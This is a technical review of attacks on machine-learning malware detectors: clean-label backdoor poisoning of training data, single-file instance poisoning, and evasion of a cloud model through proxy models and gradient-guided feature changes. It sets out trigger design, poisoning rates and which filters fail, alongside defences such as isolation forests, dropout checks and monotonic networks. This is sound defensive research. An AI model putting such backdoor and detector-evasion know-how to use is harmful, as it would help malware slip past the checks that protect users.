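Here φ₀ is a baseline and every other φ is the contribution of one feature. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards malware and a negative one towards harmless. Adding up the absolute values of a feature's contributions over all files measures how much the model relies on that feature.

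The researchers tried two approaches. The first set the most influential features to values that were rare or had little effect on the verdict. The model's evidence about such values is weak, so a few thousand poisoned files can outweigh it. The second built up a pattern that many harmless programs already shared, which made the poisoned files harder to tell from ordinary software.

They attacked two models trained on EMBER's 600,000 labelled files. One was a neural network, and the other used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. The table shows what percentage of malware with the pattern the poisoned models still detected. For the Windows models, the researchers counted only malware that the clean model had caught, so those figures would be 100% without the attack.

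| Files and model | Pattern | Poisoned share of training set | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, LightGBM | 8 features, freely chosen | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | 32 features, freely chosen | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, LightGBM | 17 editable features, rare values | 1% | 59% |
| Windows, neural network | 17 editable features, rare values | 1% | 41% |
| PDF documents, random forest | 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
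| Android apps, linear model | 30 features | 2% | 43% |

The first two rows assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In a real program, some features depend on one another and others are very hard to control, so the researchers were left with 17 features they could use. Limiting the attack to these made it much weaker, although doubling the poison to 2% restored it to about its original strength against LightGBM. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average in the unrestricted LightGBM attack.

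The researchers also ran marked programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. All the successfully marked harmless programs kept their label, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still worked. An attacker could accept that loss if they had many samples or wrote the malware to fit the pattern.

The attacker needs to know which features the model uses, but not necessarily the model itself. Severi and colleagues chose the pattern with a proxy model, which is the attacker's imitation of the target, and used only the editable features. The poisoned models detected about 55% of the marked malware.

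### Hiding a single file

A vendor might notice if its new model suddenly missed a whole malware family. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) therefore tried to make the model miss one chosen file while still catching the rest of its family. They added the same three extra sections to that file and to the harmless files most similar to it.

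They repeated this for 23,400 malware files from 234 families. Detection of the target fell to zero when poisoned files made up, on average, 7.5% of the training set for a neural network and 8.7% for LightGBM. In the attacker's best case, less than 4% was enough. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attack also hid several real WannaCry ransomware samples when 8% of the training set was poisoned.

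According to the paper's abstract, detection fell from 99.23% to 0%. In the experiments, however, 99.23% is the success rate of a defence against a different attack, which targets whole families. The clean models had overall accuracies of 97.9% and 95.7%.

Even 7.5% of EMBER's labelled training files is 45,000 files, and Shapira and colleagues estimated that an attack on a real vendor would take a few million. They suggested that a botnet could upload the files, or an attacker could hide the pattern in a popular open-source library so that other people's programs would carry it. Either would take far more effort than poisoning F-Secure's table with one machine.

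### Thirty files instead of thousands

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) needed far fewer poisoned files. They built the pattern from values in the emptiest parts of each feature's range and added it to harmless files that were unlike most other harmless files. When the pattern used 16 features that an attacker could edit in real programs, 30 poisoned files cut a neural network's detection of malware carrying the pattern to 0.02%. Those 30 files were 0.01% of the 300,000 harmless files in the training set. In one unrestricted test, a single poisoned file was enough.

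Adding more poisoned files did not always strengthen the backdoor. Adding many typical harmless files with the pattern weakened it, because the model could classify them correctly from their other features. A vendor therefore cannot judge its risk from the share of suspicious files alone.

The result applies mainly to neural networks. An attack that Tian and colleagues prepared using a neural network was relatively ineffective against LightGBM, even with thousands of poisoned files. They attribute this to the way LightGBM's decision trees divide files by a series of if-then rules.

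Their tests also showed that some of the success reported earlier came from evasion rather than poisoning. When they recreated Severi and colleagues' blended pattern with 16 freely chosen features, a neural network trained without poisoned files detected only 19% of the malware that had it.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

An attacker may want to make the model worse in general instead of hiding particular malware. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless programs to look malicious to an existing detector, and malware to look harmless. They then added these files, correctly labeled, to the training data of a LightGBM model.

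In a set of 30,000 files with 10% contamination, altered harmless files did more damage than altered malware. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model detected 83.9% of malware when the altered files were harmless and 86.1% when they were malware. But the damage could be very small. In a set of 2,000 files, detection was 62.4% before poisoning and between 59.6% and 63.8% after it, depending on the tool that altered the files. Using correctly labelled files to damage the model in general therefore seems a worse use of an attacker's effort than using them to plant a backdoor.

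Backdoors against LightGBM have become stronger. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) kept the features in the pattern fixed and varied only their values and the harmless files that carried the pattern. The next table gives some results on a 2024 version of EMBER with 1% poison. "Success" is the share of previously detected malware that passed as harmless. The last column shows how many poisoned files an isolation forest removed when the attacker had used malware-like files.

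| Values in the pattern | Success with random harmless files | Success with malware-like harmless files | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Shared by real harmless files | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| Low influence, and often found together | 11% | 99% | 10% |

In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the pattern that best escaped the filters was also the weakest against LightGBM. The last row of this table shows an attack that is both strong and hard to filter, but Utomo and colleagues changed only the lists of measurements and did not build working programs with these patterns.

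In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did alter real programs. Their targets, MalConv and MalConvGCG, are neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, so the attacker doesn't need to know a list of features. The attack takes place when the vendor updates an existing model with newly collected files. Before adding the pattern, the researchers modified harmless programs until the current model rated them similar to malware. To do this, the attacker must be able to query the model many times and see its scores.

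With 320 poisoned files among 32,000, the backdoor worked on 73% or 65% of malware against MalConv, depending on how the researchers modified the programs. The pattern alone worked on 5%. Against MalConvGCG, the method raised the success rate only from 10% to 14%. These figures are averages over five runs, and the MalConv results are lower than the rate of over 90% reported in the paper's summary. When the researchers combined the method with a stronger pattern from earlier research, the success rate against MalConvGCG exceeded 99%.

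Most of the modified files would also have kept their harmless label. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of them to VirusTotal, where each file received about 0.5 detections from antivirus engines on average. Only 1% reached five detections, the threshold for malware in the 2024 version of EMBER.

### Removing the poison

A vendor can filter the files before training, repair the model afterwards, or change the features to leave less room for a backdoor. Each of these teams tried at least one of these defences, except Kozák and Jureček, who tested none.

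| Study | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Isolation forest | Removed all 6,000 poisoned files with rare values, but only 204 with the blended pattern (LightGBM) |
| Severi and colleagues | Clustering and spectral signatures | Removed 328 to 3,825 of the 6,000, along with at least 45,000 harmless files (LightGBM) |
| Shapira and colleagues | Accuracy check for each malware family | Caught 73% of attacks on single files, with 70% false positives (LightGBM) |
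| Shapira and colleagues | Autoencoder | Caught 16%, with 1.3% false positives |
| Shapira and colleagues | Out-of-distribution detection | Caught 44%, with 15% false positives |
| Tian and colleagues | Eight existing defences | Five were ineffective; three helped in some cases |
| Utomo and colleagues | Isolation forest, clustering and spectral signatures | Caught most files with rare values and far fewer with the better-hidden patterns |
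| Xin and colleagues | Detection of marked inputs | Missed all of them at a false positive rate of 5% |
| Xin and colleagues | Pruning and retraining | Reduced success from 95% to 89% on MalConv |
| Xin and colleagues | Isolating poison during training | Found none of 320 files on MalConv and 8 on MalConvGCG, and ruined both models' accuracy |

The isolation forest, an outlier filter that F-Secure's researchers had rejected, was the most successful defence against obvious patterns. In Severi and colleagues' LightGBM test, it also discarded about 11,000 of 300,000 harmless files, a small loss for a vendor with plenty of data. But it worked only when they limited it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poison.

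An autoencoder here learns to reproduce clean files and flags files it reproduces with a large error. Shapira and colleagues got more promising results from out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs that make the model unusually uncertain. Even so, a false positive rate of 15% would be too high for a product.

Tian and colleagues tested eight defences. One, which adds noise during training, restored detection of the marked Windows malware to 100% but reduced overall accuracy from about 99% to 86%. Another recognised poisoned models with 84% accuracy on Windows data, but its 53% accuracy on Android data was close to guessing. An autoencoder helped on Android but failed on Windows.

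The researchers then merged rare feature values with neighbouring ones, which removed most of the empty regions that the attack exploits. Small numbers of poisoned files no longer worked, and accuracy stayed at 99.2%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. More than 2,000 poisoned files could still cut detection of marked malware to below 42%, but the autoencoder now worked on Windows data too and raised detection to 95%.

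*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), also led by Severi, presents a defence that works with any type of model and needs no separate set of clean files. The paper reports that the defence made backdoors less successful in several scenarios, with few false positives. It could suit a vendor that cannot be sure any large part of its collection is clean.

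Even the models trained without poisoned files in this research raise far more false alarms than a product could acceptably raise. Tian and colleagues' neural network wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless files, almost 500 times the rate that Kaspersky chose for its 2021 test. These experiments therefore do not show how much malware a backdoor would hide in a product set to raise fewer false alarms.

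### Has it happened?

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates incidents, which happened outside a test, from exercises, in which researchers demonstrated an attack. All the experiments above are exercises. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of an ATLAS record, lists one relevant case as an incident by an unknown actor and dates it to 2020.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all had the same compile time (when source code is turned into an executable file). The researchers concluded that someone had used the tool metame to rewrite one file into many variants. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the variants did not always run but still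 received the family's label. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of the original write-up, adds that several vendors had begun classifying the files as this ransomware although most would not run.

The write-up concludes that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family. There is good evidence that someone flooded a shared feed and that vendors labelled broken files as malware. The evidence of an effect on detectors is much weaker, because the case summary gives no before-and-after figures for any detector. The uploader's purpose is also unknown, and the files were not a clean-label backdoor. Broken files labelled as ransomware could degrade a model or cause false alarms, but they would not obviously help working ransomware evade detection.

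An older, unproven case dates from August 2015, when Reuters reported claims by two former Kaspersky employees that the company, aiming to damage its rivals, had secretly tricked their products into flagging harmless files. One alleged method was to alter common files so that they looked infected and submit them anonymously to VirusTotal. This would have worked on any vendor that copied others' verdicts, whether or not it used machine learning. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign.

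According to the same Reuters report, Kaspersky had openly run a related experiment in which it declared ten harmless files malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. Kaspersky presented this in 2010 as evidence that competitors copied its work. The experiment also showed that one false verdict could spread to many vendors, so an attacker's lack of control over labels provides less protection than it is supposed to.

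No clean-label backdoor in a commercial malware detector is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because backdoors are hard to notice and a vendor that found one would have little reason to announce it.

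## Can malware evade a cloud model whose features are computed locally?

An attacker who cannot influence a model's training can still look for malware that the finished model misses. In 2021, Kaspersky tested such an attack on a detector that computes features on the endpoint but runs its model in the cloud. The attacker trains only a proxy model, which imitates the detector. Changes to malware that fooled the proxies also fooled the original model, about as often as changes designed with full knowledge of that model.

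MITRE ATLAS lists the test as case AML.CS0014. AVID classifies it as an adversarial example at the deployment stage, meaning evasion.

### The network and its features

Kaspersky trained the test network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The network classifies Windows programs without running them. Its features include the number and size of a program's sections (the blocks that make it up), statistics about the bytes in each section, and the program's text strings.

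A program can contain any number of strings, but the network takes an input of fixed length. Kaspersky therefore used a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. The software uses fixed formulas to map each string to a few positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. Different strings can share a bit. Adding a string to a file can change bits from 0 to 1 but can't change any back to 0.

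### Following the gradient

Someone who has a copy of a neural network can calculate how a small change in each feature would affect the score. These rates of change form the gradient. If F is the malware score and x the list of features, one step of the attack is

x′ = fix(x − ε × ∂F/∂x)

where ε is the step size and "fix" corrects any value that a working program could not have. The attacker repeats the step until the score falls below the threshold.

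Kaspersky's attack only added new sections and left the existing ones alone, which usually doesn't affect how a program runs. The corrections enforced three limits:

- Sizes had to stay within a reasonable range.
- The byte counts for a section had to add up to its size and agree with its other statistics.
- String bits could change from 0 to 1 but not back.

For the strings, each step turned on the single bit that the gradient favoured most.

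An attacker can sometimes evade detection by changing only features that the malware doesn't need, as in this invented example. Suppose a network computes the score 1.2 + 0.9u − 0.4v and flags any file that scores above 1. The variable u counts signs of malware that the program needs to work, and v counts harmless-looking strings. A file with u = 2 and v = 1 scores 2.6. The attacker can't lower u without breaking the program, but can raise v. At v = 6 the score is 0.6, so the file is no longer flagged.

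### Results with full knowledge of the network

Kaspersky first assumed that the attacker had the network itself. The table shows the share of previously detected malware that the network missed after the changes.

| What the attack could change | Detections removed |
|---|---|
| Strings and added sections | 89% |
| Strings only | 80% |
| Added sections only | 73% |
| One average section, the same for every file | 17% |
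| A few average sections, one for each group of similar ones | 25% to 30% |

If all the malware in the test collection had been altered this way, the network would have caught about 7% of it instead of 60%, at its threshold of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. Protecting only the strings or only the section statistics would have helped little, because altering either one was enough for most files to evade detection. The attack on sections worked best when it added seven.

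Some string bits lowered the score for many files. The researchers traced these bits back to strings that are common in ordinary software, such as the names of functions that display message boxes. Running the attack in reverse, to make harmless files look malicious, produced names associated with downloading files or reading other programs' memory. The network had therefore learned plausible associations, but it is vulnerable because a file can contain a string that the program never uses.

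Kaspersky's 17% result for a single universal section is only weak evidence that an attacker would have to tailor the changes to each file. Kaspersky made that section by averaging the ones from separate attacks, which it called a naive approach. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot of the University of Toronto instead searched directly for one change that would work on many files. When they applied it to all the malware in their Windows training set, between 78% and 100% of the files evaded detection, depending on how large a change they allowed. Their classifier had learned from about 22,000 files, so the result may not carry over to a network trained on 300 million.

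### Attacking through a proxy model

Unlike the researchers who bypassed Cylance in 2019, an outsider attacking a cloud model cannot inspect it or calculate its gradient. Kaspersky's gray-box attack therefore worked as follows:

1. Learn which features the product computes by studying the code on the endpoint.
2. Collect malicious and harmless files and compute their features.
3. Scan the files with the product and record the verdicts as labels.
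4. Train a proxy model on these features and labels.
5. Follow the proxy's gradient to find changes that make it miss malware.
6. Test the same changes on the original model.

Kaspersky trained several proxies, with different numbers and sizes of layers, on files that had not been in the original training set. It labelled the files once with the verdicts of the complete product and once with those of the original network alone. An outsider can easily get the complete product's verdict by scanning a file, but to get the network's verdict they would have to isolate the cloud model's reply from the results of the product's other checks.

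The attack removed about as many detections as the one with full knowledge, and sometimes more, although it needed more steps. The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score 1.2 + 0.9u − 0.4v is now the proxy's, and the real model computes 1.0 + 0.95u − 0.3v. At v = 6, the proxy misses the file, but the real model gives it 1.1 and still flags it. One more harmless-looking string lowers the real score to 0.8. The proxy's weights are slightly wrong but have the right signs, so changes that lower its score also lower the real one.

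Researchers call this transfer, meaning that changes designed for one model also work on another. Kaspersky had no access to competitors' models but presumed that they were vulnerable too, and cited successful attacks on classifiers built from decision trees. Yang, Lie and Papernot gave their attacker only 10% of the original training data, and the proxy models built from it were enough to produce the results above.

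An attacker may not need to know the features. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built imitations of 11 antivirus products, including Kaspersky's and Microsoft's, using only the files' raw bytes and each product's verdict of malicious or harmless. On average, the imitations agreed with the products on 97.4% of test files. Building the training data took about 67 scans per piece of malware, so the method suits products that an attacker can run locally without a limit on scans.

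An imitation that usually agrees with a product doesn't guarantee successful evasion. Two older kinds of imitation agreed with the products about 94.5% of the time, but when the researchers altered malware by common methods, these imitations missed far more of it than the new ones did. An imitation can give the right verdict on ordinary files for different reasons from the product, so an attacker who relies on it may change the wrong things.

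### Altered files or altered lists of features?

According to the MITRE ATLAS record, the researchers made malicious files and tested them against the antimalware product. Kaspersky's own article describes an algorithm that edits lists of features and reports how the original network scored the edited lists. But it does not describe building programs with those features, running them, or scanning them with the complete product.

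The distinction matters because the endpoint on a victim's machine computes the features from the actual file, so the attacker needs a working file that produces the right ones. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) states the requirement formally. If φ turns a file x into features and f is the classifier, the attacker needs a change δ to the file such that

f(φ(x + δ)) = harmless

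Changing φ(x) directly is easier, but there may be no file with the resulting features. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) say that in a real attack, the altered file must keep a valid format, still run, and still do its harm. Kozák and Jureček mention an earlier attack that fooled other classifiers 98% to 100% of the time with altered lists of features, but its inventors had no method for turning the lists back into programs.

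Kaspersky's limits make its lists much more realistic than arbitrary ones, since adding sections and strings to a program is fairly simple. But the researchers also simplified the problem by having their algorithm turn on only the chosen bit. A real string turns on several bits, some of which may raise the score. Kaspersky wrote that modelling this more precisely had almost no effect on the process, but gave no figures.

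On Kaspersky's *Artificial intelligence* page, lead data scientist Alexey Antonov explains the idea as gluing pieces of data to a malicious file until the model stops recognising it. This describes the kind of change the algorithm represents, but it isn't evidence that the team tested working malware. The 89% is best read as the share of detections that plausible changes to features could remove, and the share for working malware could be lower.

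### What the rest of the product might have caught

Kaspersky says that fooling this network would not by itself get malware past its product. The product also uses detection rules, other models, observations of running programs and statistics from the cloud, and human analysts examine unclear cases. According to the article, the network at the chosen threshold detected about 60% of the malware that the complete product detected, so the other components caught the roughly 40% that it missed. But that malware was ordinary, and Kaspersky did not report how many of the altered samples the other components would have caught.

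Attacks tend to work less well on complete products than on single models. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) summarises several earlier results. One attack from 2024 evaded a public decision-tree model 54% of the time but leading antivirus engines only 2.3% of the time on average. MAB-Malware, which learns by trial and error which changes to make, evaded a similar public model about 75% of the time and three leading products between 32% and 48% of the time. One exception is an attack from 2021 that rewrote bytes in Windows programs and evaded commercial products up to 85% of the time.

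Yang, Wang and colleagues ran experiments that help explain the gap. They altered malware in three ways and scanned the altered files with the real products. GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs much as Kaspersky's attack did, evaded detection 9% of the time on average. MalGuise, another general method, evaded it 21% of the time. A third method changed only the small parts of a file that the imitation model had identified as important to the product's verdict, and it evaded detection 84% of the time. Against Kaspersky's product, the rates were 9%, 26% and 86%.

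For about 93% of the malware examined, the products' static verdicts depended on fewer than 20 places in the file. This is consistent with the products relying heavily on short, fixed patterns. Adding harmless content might mislead a neural network, but it leaves these patterns in place for the product to find, whereas a method that locates the patterns can remove them.

The 84% figure comes from tests of static scanning alone, in isolated environments. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cloud analysis or monitoring of the running program might still catch the altered files. They also left out malware whose detection depended on more places in the file. Of the 48 altered programs they checked, 92% still worked. Seven months later, after the vendors' ordinary updates, the evasion rate had fallen by about seven percentage points on average for the seven products they could still test,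 so the updates had not removed the weakness.

Kaspersky tested a network of the kind that runs in its cloud, without the surrounding checks, while Yang, Wang and colleagues tested local checks without the cloud. Neither result shows how likely altered malware is to get past both the cloud network and the local checks and then run without triggering an alarm. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) notes that earlier work on detectors with several layers had not considered how each layer influences the next. Multiplying two layers' evasion rates would give the chance of evading both only if the layers failed independently, but a single change to a file may help malware evade both.

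### Some models resist added content better than others

How easily malware evades a detector depends heavily on the detector's features and model. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 static detectors trained on the same Windows programs in *EXE-Bench*. They altered 5,000 pieces of malware by rewriting unused header bytes or inserting content, sometimes several megabytes of it. The attacker received the model's scores and could make up to 500 queries per file. They also tried every altered file on all the other models to test whether the evasion transferred.

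The robustness score summarises how many altered files a model still detects as the changes grow. The best possible score is 1. A decision-tree model that uses features chosen by experts scored 0.80. MalConv, which reads raw bytes, scored 0.18, and a network that treats a program as a picture scored 0.01. Another network that reads raw bytes scored 0.79, perhaps partly because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes and so misses much of the added content.

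The expert features resemble Kaspersky's, but their score of 0.80 is compatible with the loss of 89% of detections in Kaspersky's test because the attacks differed. Kaspersky attacked a neural network by following its gradient and edited the features directly, while Ponte and colleagues had to change real files and used trial and error. Decision trees also have no gradient to follow. The comparison suggests that good features help, but doesn't show that a network using them is safe from a stronger attack.

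Kozák and Jureček likewise found that an attack's success depends on the model and the method. Malware altered by their seven generators evaded the targeted models 36% to 93% of the time. When they reversed the generators to make harmless programs look malicious, the attacks succeeded 16% to 98% of the time. Such false alarms can block legitimate software and make users distrust the product.

### Defences that Kaspersky tested

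Kaspersky tried three defences on its network. One was distillation, which trains a second network on the scores of the first. In some other applications this makes gradients less useful to an attacker, but Kaspersky's second network was still easy to fool.

Adding noise during training did not work either. The researchers gave each file a random number of artificial sections and turned on each string bit with a probability of 5%, hoping the network would learn to ignore irrelevant additions. But the attacker chooses additions to lower the score, and random additions rarely resemble them.

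The third defence used dropout, a technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use it only in training. Kaspersky left it on while scoring each file several times, and found that the scores of altered malware varied more than those of unaltered malware. Flagging files whose scores varied beyond a set limit caught half of the altered samples and about 10% of the originals.

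Those originals were malware too, so flagging them would do no harm in practice. The article gives no false positive rate for harmless files, which a vendor would need. If the test also flagged 10% of harmless files, it would raise 10,000 times as many false alarms as the network's own threshold allows. An attacker who knew about the test could look for changes that keep the variation low. Kaspersky did not report trying this.

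Another common defence, adversarial training, adds altered malware with correct labels to the training data. Kaspersky's article reports no test of it. Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, argues that its success depends on a combination of factors, including the features, the model's flexibility and how realistic the altered examples are. It is also slow. Ponte and colleagues left it out of their benchmark partly because the fastest published method took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, a thousandth of the number Kaspersky had.

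### Monotonic networks

The last defence in Kaspersky's article is a monotonic network, whose score cannot fall when a feature rises. One way to build one is to allow no negative weights and use only internal functions that never decrease. If added content can only raise the features, it cannot lower the malware score. Kaspersky proposed this approach but gave no results for it. One paper the article cites, *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), is about detecting malware from its behaviour while it runs.

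Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state when the guarantee holds. Write P ≤ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the changes available. The detector resists all of these changes if two conditions are met:

- whenever P ≤ P′, every feature of P′ is at least as large as the same feature of P
- whenever no feature falls, the score doesn't fall either

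An attacker's change cannot lower any feature, so it cannot lower the score, and a file above the threshold stays above it. This proof holds for changes of any size. Guarantees designed for images usually cover only small changes, which makes them less suitable for malware, because a victim won't notice a few extra megabytes in a program.

String bits meet the first condition when an attacker only adds strings, but proportions don't, because added content can lower them. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value, their share is 10%. Adding 1,000 bytes with other values reduces the share to 5% but leaves the count at 100. Gimenez and colleagues therefore warn against histograms that record shares. Kaspersky's features included byte histograms and entropy, a measure of how evenly the byte values are distributed. To meet the condition, Kaspersky's network would need to record these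 in a form that added content cannot lower.

The guarantee also covers only the changes included in the attacker model. Someone who has the malware's source code can lower a feature's value by removing a suspicious function or replacing it with an equivalent one. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) states the same limit, that the only way to fool such a model is to remove features associated with malware. Gimenez and colleagues also propose a model that learns from examples which substitutions attackers make, but it protects only against the kinds of change in those examples.

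Monotonic models are harder to evade but detect malware less well, because they can't treat anything as evidence that a file is harmless. In the invented example, the real model subtracts 0.3 for each harmless-looking string. A monotonic version would have to give these strings a weight of zero or more. With a weight of zero, the malware scores 2.9 however many strings the attacker adds, but a legitimate program with u = 2 and hundreds of harmless-looking strings also scores 2.9. To avoid flagging that program, the vendor would have to raise the threshold and miss more malware.

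Published results for monotonic classifiers vary widely. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports about 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate under 2%. An earlier monotonic classifier, tested over time on more than 1.1 million programs, detected only 62% of malware. None of these classifiers is known to have a false positive rate anywhere near one in 100,000. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that researchers in several studies evaded a version of MalConv with non-negative weights by appending content, an attack it was supposed to resist.

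Models with other guarantees can still be evaded. Ponte and colleagues tested certified models, many of which divide a file into pieces, classify each piece and decide the verdict by vote. All six certified versions of MalConv scored between 0.05 and 0.14 for robustness, below the ordinary version's 0.18. The mathematical guarantees cover only limited changes to a file, but the attacks could insert enough harmless content to change the result of the vote. These low scores came from reusing files made to fool other detectors, because designing attacks for the certified models would have taken too much computing power.

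### Evading a classifier and a drift detector together

Malware and legitimate software change over time, which is called drift, so some systems pair the classifier with a second model, a drift detector, that flags unfamiliar files. Human analysts examine the most unusual ones. To evade such a system, malware must be altered so that the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector doesn't flag it.

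Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on a malware classifier with and without a drift detector called CADE, using Windows and Android malware. They assumed that the attacker could increase feature values but not decrease them, and for Windows programs only 17 of 2,381 features could change. Larger changes generally made attacks on the classifier alone more successful, but could make them less successful when CADE was added.

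CADE compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and measures how far the file lies from the typical harmless and malicious files in its training data. Extreme feature values can push malware well into the classifier's harmless region while making it unlike any harmless file in that data. An attacker whose proxy imitates only the classifier can't tell when this happens. Changes prepared with a proxy of CADE's own model remained more effective as they grew larger.

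Against a different drift detector, Transcendent, the proxy classifier sometimes produced better attacks than the proxy of the compression model when the changes were large. Transcendent measures how far a file lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so an extreme file can appear clearly harmless. The full version of the Toronto paper also reports much higher attack success against Transcendent when the detector used the malware classifier's own internal values. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the vendor uses may therefore choose the wrong kind of proxy.

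As in Kaspersky's test, the researchers changed lists of features and did not build working programs. They also gave the defenders a lot of help from human analysts. In most experiments, analysts examined the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection, which was 8% of the 6,212 Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 Android files. Ling and colleagues cite Kaspersky's figure of about 360,000 malicious files detected per day in 2020, and 8% of that is almost 29,000 files a day. With fewer analysts per file, more of the altered malware would escape inspection.

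Attackers can also plan for drift detectors. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies how the size and number of changes to malware affect the chance of evasion and the signs of drift when the altered malware stays similar to the original data. An attacker who makes only small changes to avoid triggering a drift detector may fail to fool the classifier, so the detector can make evasion harder even when it doesn't flag the file.

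## Which design choices protect detection split between machine and cloud?

A vendor can make poisoning and evasion harder without changing the detection model by controlling which contributions its server accepts, who may contribute, how much a scan reveals, and when a new model reaches customers. Researchers have tested few of these choices on antimalware products, so several are supported only by reasoning or small experiments.

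### Checking what clients send

The simplest check rejects contributions that no honest client could send. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend listing every field in a local model and setting an allowed range for each. In the process-launch model, this stops the attack that used negative counts, but not attacks that use numbers an honest machine could have produced, such as 410 extra launches.

A stricter server could require proof that the vendor's own software produced the contribution. The product can sign each local model with a secret key, but someone who controls the machine may extract the key or change the table before the product signs it. Hardware attestation makes both attacks harder. A protected chip in the device records and signs fingerprints of the software that starts, so the server can check that the machine runs unmodified code. The vendor then has to exclude machines without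 a suitable chip and trust that neither the chip nor the attested software has an exploitable flaw.

Attestation can't show that the recorded events were genuine activity. The owner of a machine can stage them by really starting the programs, and the unmodified software will report them accurately. Staging 410 launches in a day takes one every three and a half minutes. The 145,920 launches for postgres.exe starting conhost.exe would take 1.7 per second all day, and the 2.7 million for cabarc.exe about 31 per second. A real machine could handle even that rate, since the busiest honest client in the 2020 data averaged 65 per second.

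Signing can also protect the vendor's own training files. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, suggest signing each file together with its label, so that a later change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker can then poison only new files, and the vendor can return to an earlier, clean collection. But a clean-label backdoor arrives in new files with correct labels, so the vendor would sign the poisoned files too.

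### Making fake clients expensive

Most attacks get easier with more clients, so the price of a client matters. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend strong authentication, which costs the attacker more if each identity requires a payment, a licence or a secret signing key. If a licence cost €30, 50 clients would cost €1,500, and 200 clients, or 0.5% of a fleet of 40,000, would cost €6,000. A gang that expects a large ransom could afford either. Free trials remove that cost, and authentication doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks real customers' machines. Some services also can't identify their users because they promise anonymity.

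The server can also compare each client with its own history. When Kirichenko and colleagues added 13,683 or 145,920 false launches to one client's table, the distribution of its scores changed visibly, but a few hundred false launches were hard to detect. The method also assumes that the client was once honest, which isn't true of a fake client.

A vendor could ignore model updates from new clients for their first few weeks. The attacker would then have to pay for fake clients and keep them running in advance, though the model would also learn more slowly about new customers' software.

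### Holding back a suspect model

If a poisoned table gets through, the vendor can still look for its effect before releasing the new model. Comparing the category thresholds of successive models could reveal the larger of F-Secure's two threshold attacks, but probably not the smaller one. Adding 410 launches of one pair would barely move the thresholds.

The vendor would have to compare the ratings of individual pairs of programs to catch an attack on one pair. It could list launches typical of intrusions, such as Word starting the command prompt, and withhold any new model that rates one of them less suspicious than before. The list would miss pairs that nobody had thought of, and the attacker in F-Secure's scenario picks a pair to suit a newly found weakness. With a neural network, the vendor can test the model on known malware but doesn't know which trigger to add to the malware.

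Raff and colleagues recommend that people review new models before release. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began producing racist posts, with nobody approving its updates. They consider such reviews little effort compared with the damage. But an antimalware vendor has less time. F-Secure rebuilt its launch model every day, so most of the review would have to be automatic. Customers also keep the old model while the new one is under review, so an attacker could send obvious poison just to delay releases.

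### Separate models for servers

Marchal and colleagues suggested giving servers their own model. Servers could then help define what is normal for a server, and a poisoned table from a desktop computer could not affect them.

However, smaller groups are easier to poison. In the earlier invented example, the attacker needed 223 false launches because chance would produce about 222. If servers account for 1% of the launches in every count, the parent has 500 launches, the child 1,000 and the group 225,000. Chance would then produce 500 × 1,000 / 225,000, or about 2.2, so three false launches are enough to bring the score above 1.

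Attackers also make up a larger share of a smaller group. Ten malicious clients are 0.025% of 40,000 machines but 2.5% of a group of 400 servers. The vendor would have to verify which machines are servers, because an attacker's client could claim to be one.

### Logging and limiting queries

An attacker needs a cloud model's verdicts to evade it, so the vendor can defend itself by making them less informative and harder to collect. Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* (2018) measured the effect of hiding the score. The researchers altered malware in up to 32 ways, kept the most promising versions and altered those again. When they could use the detector's score to guide the changes, about one altered file in 60 still worked and escaped detection. When they saw only a verdict, they tried random changes, and the rate fell to one in 500.

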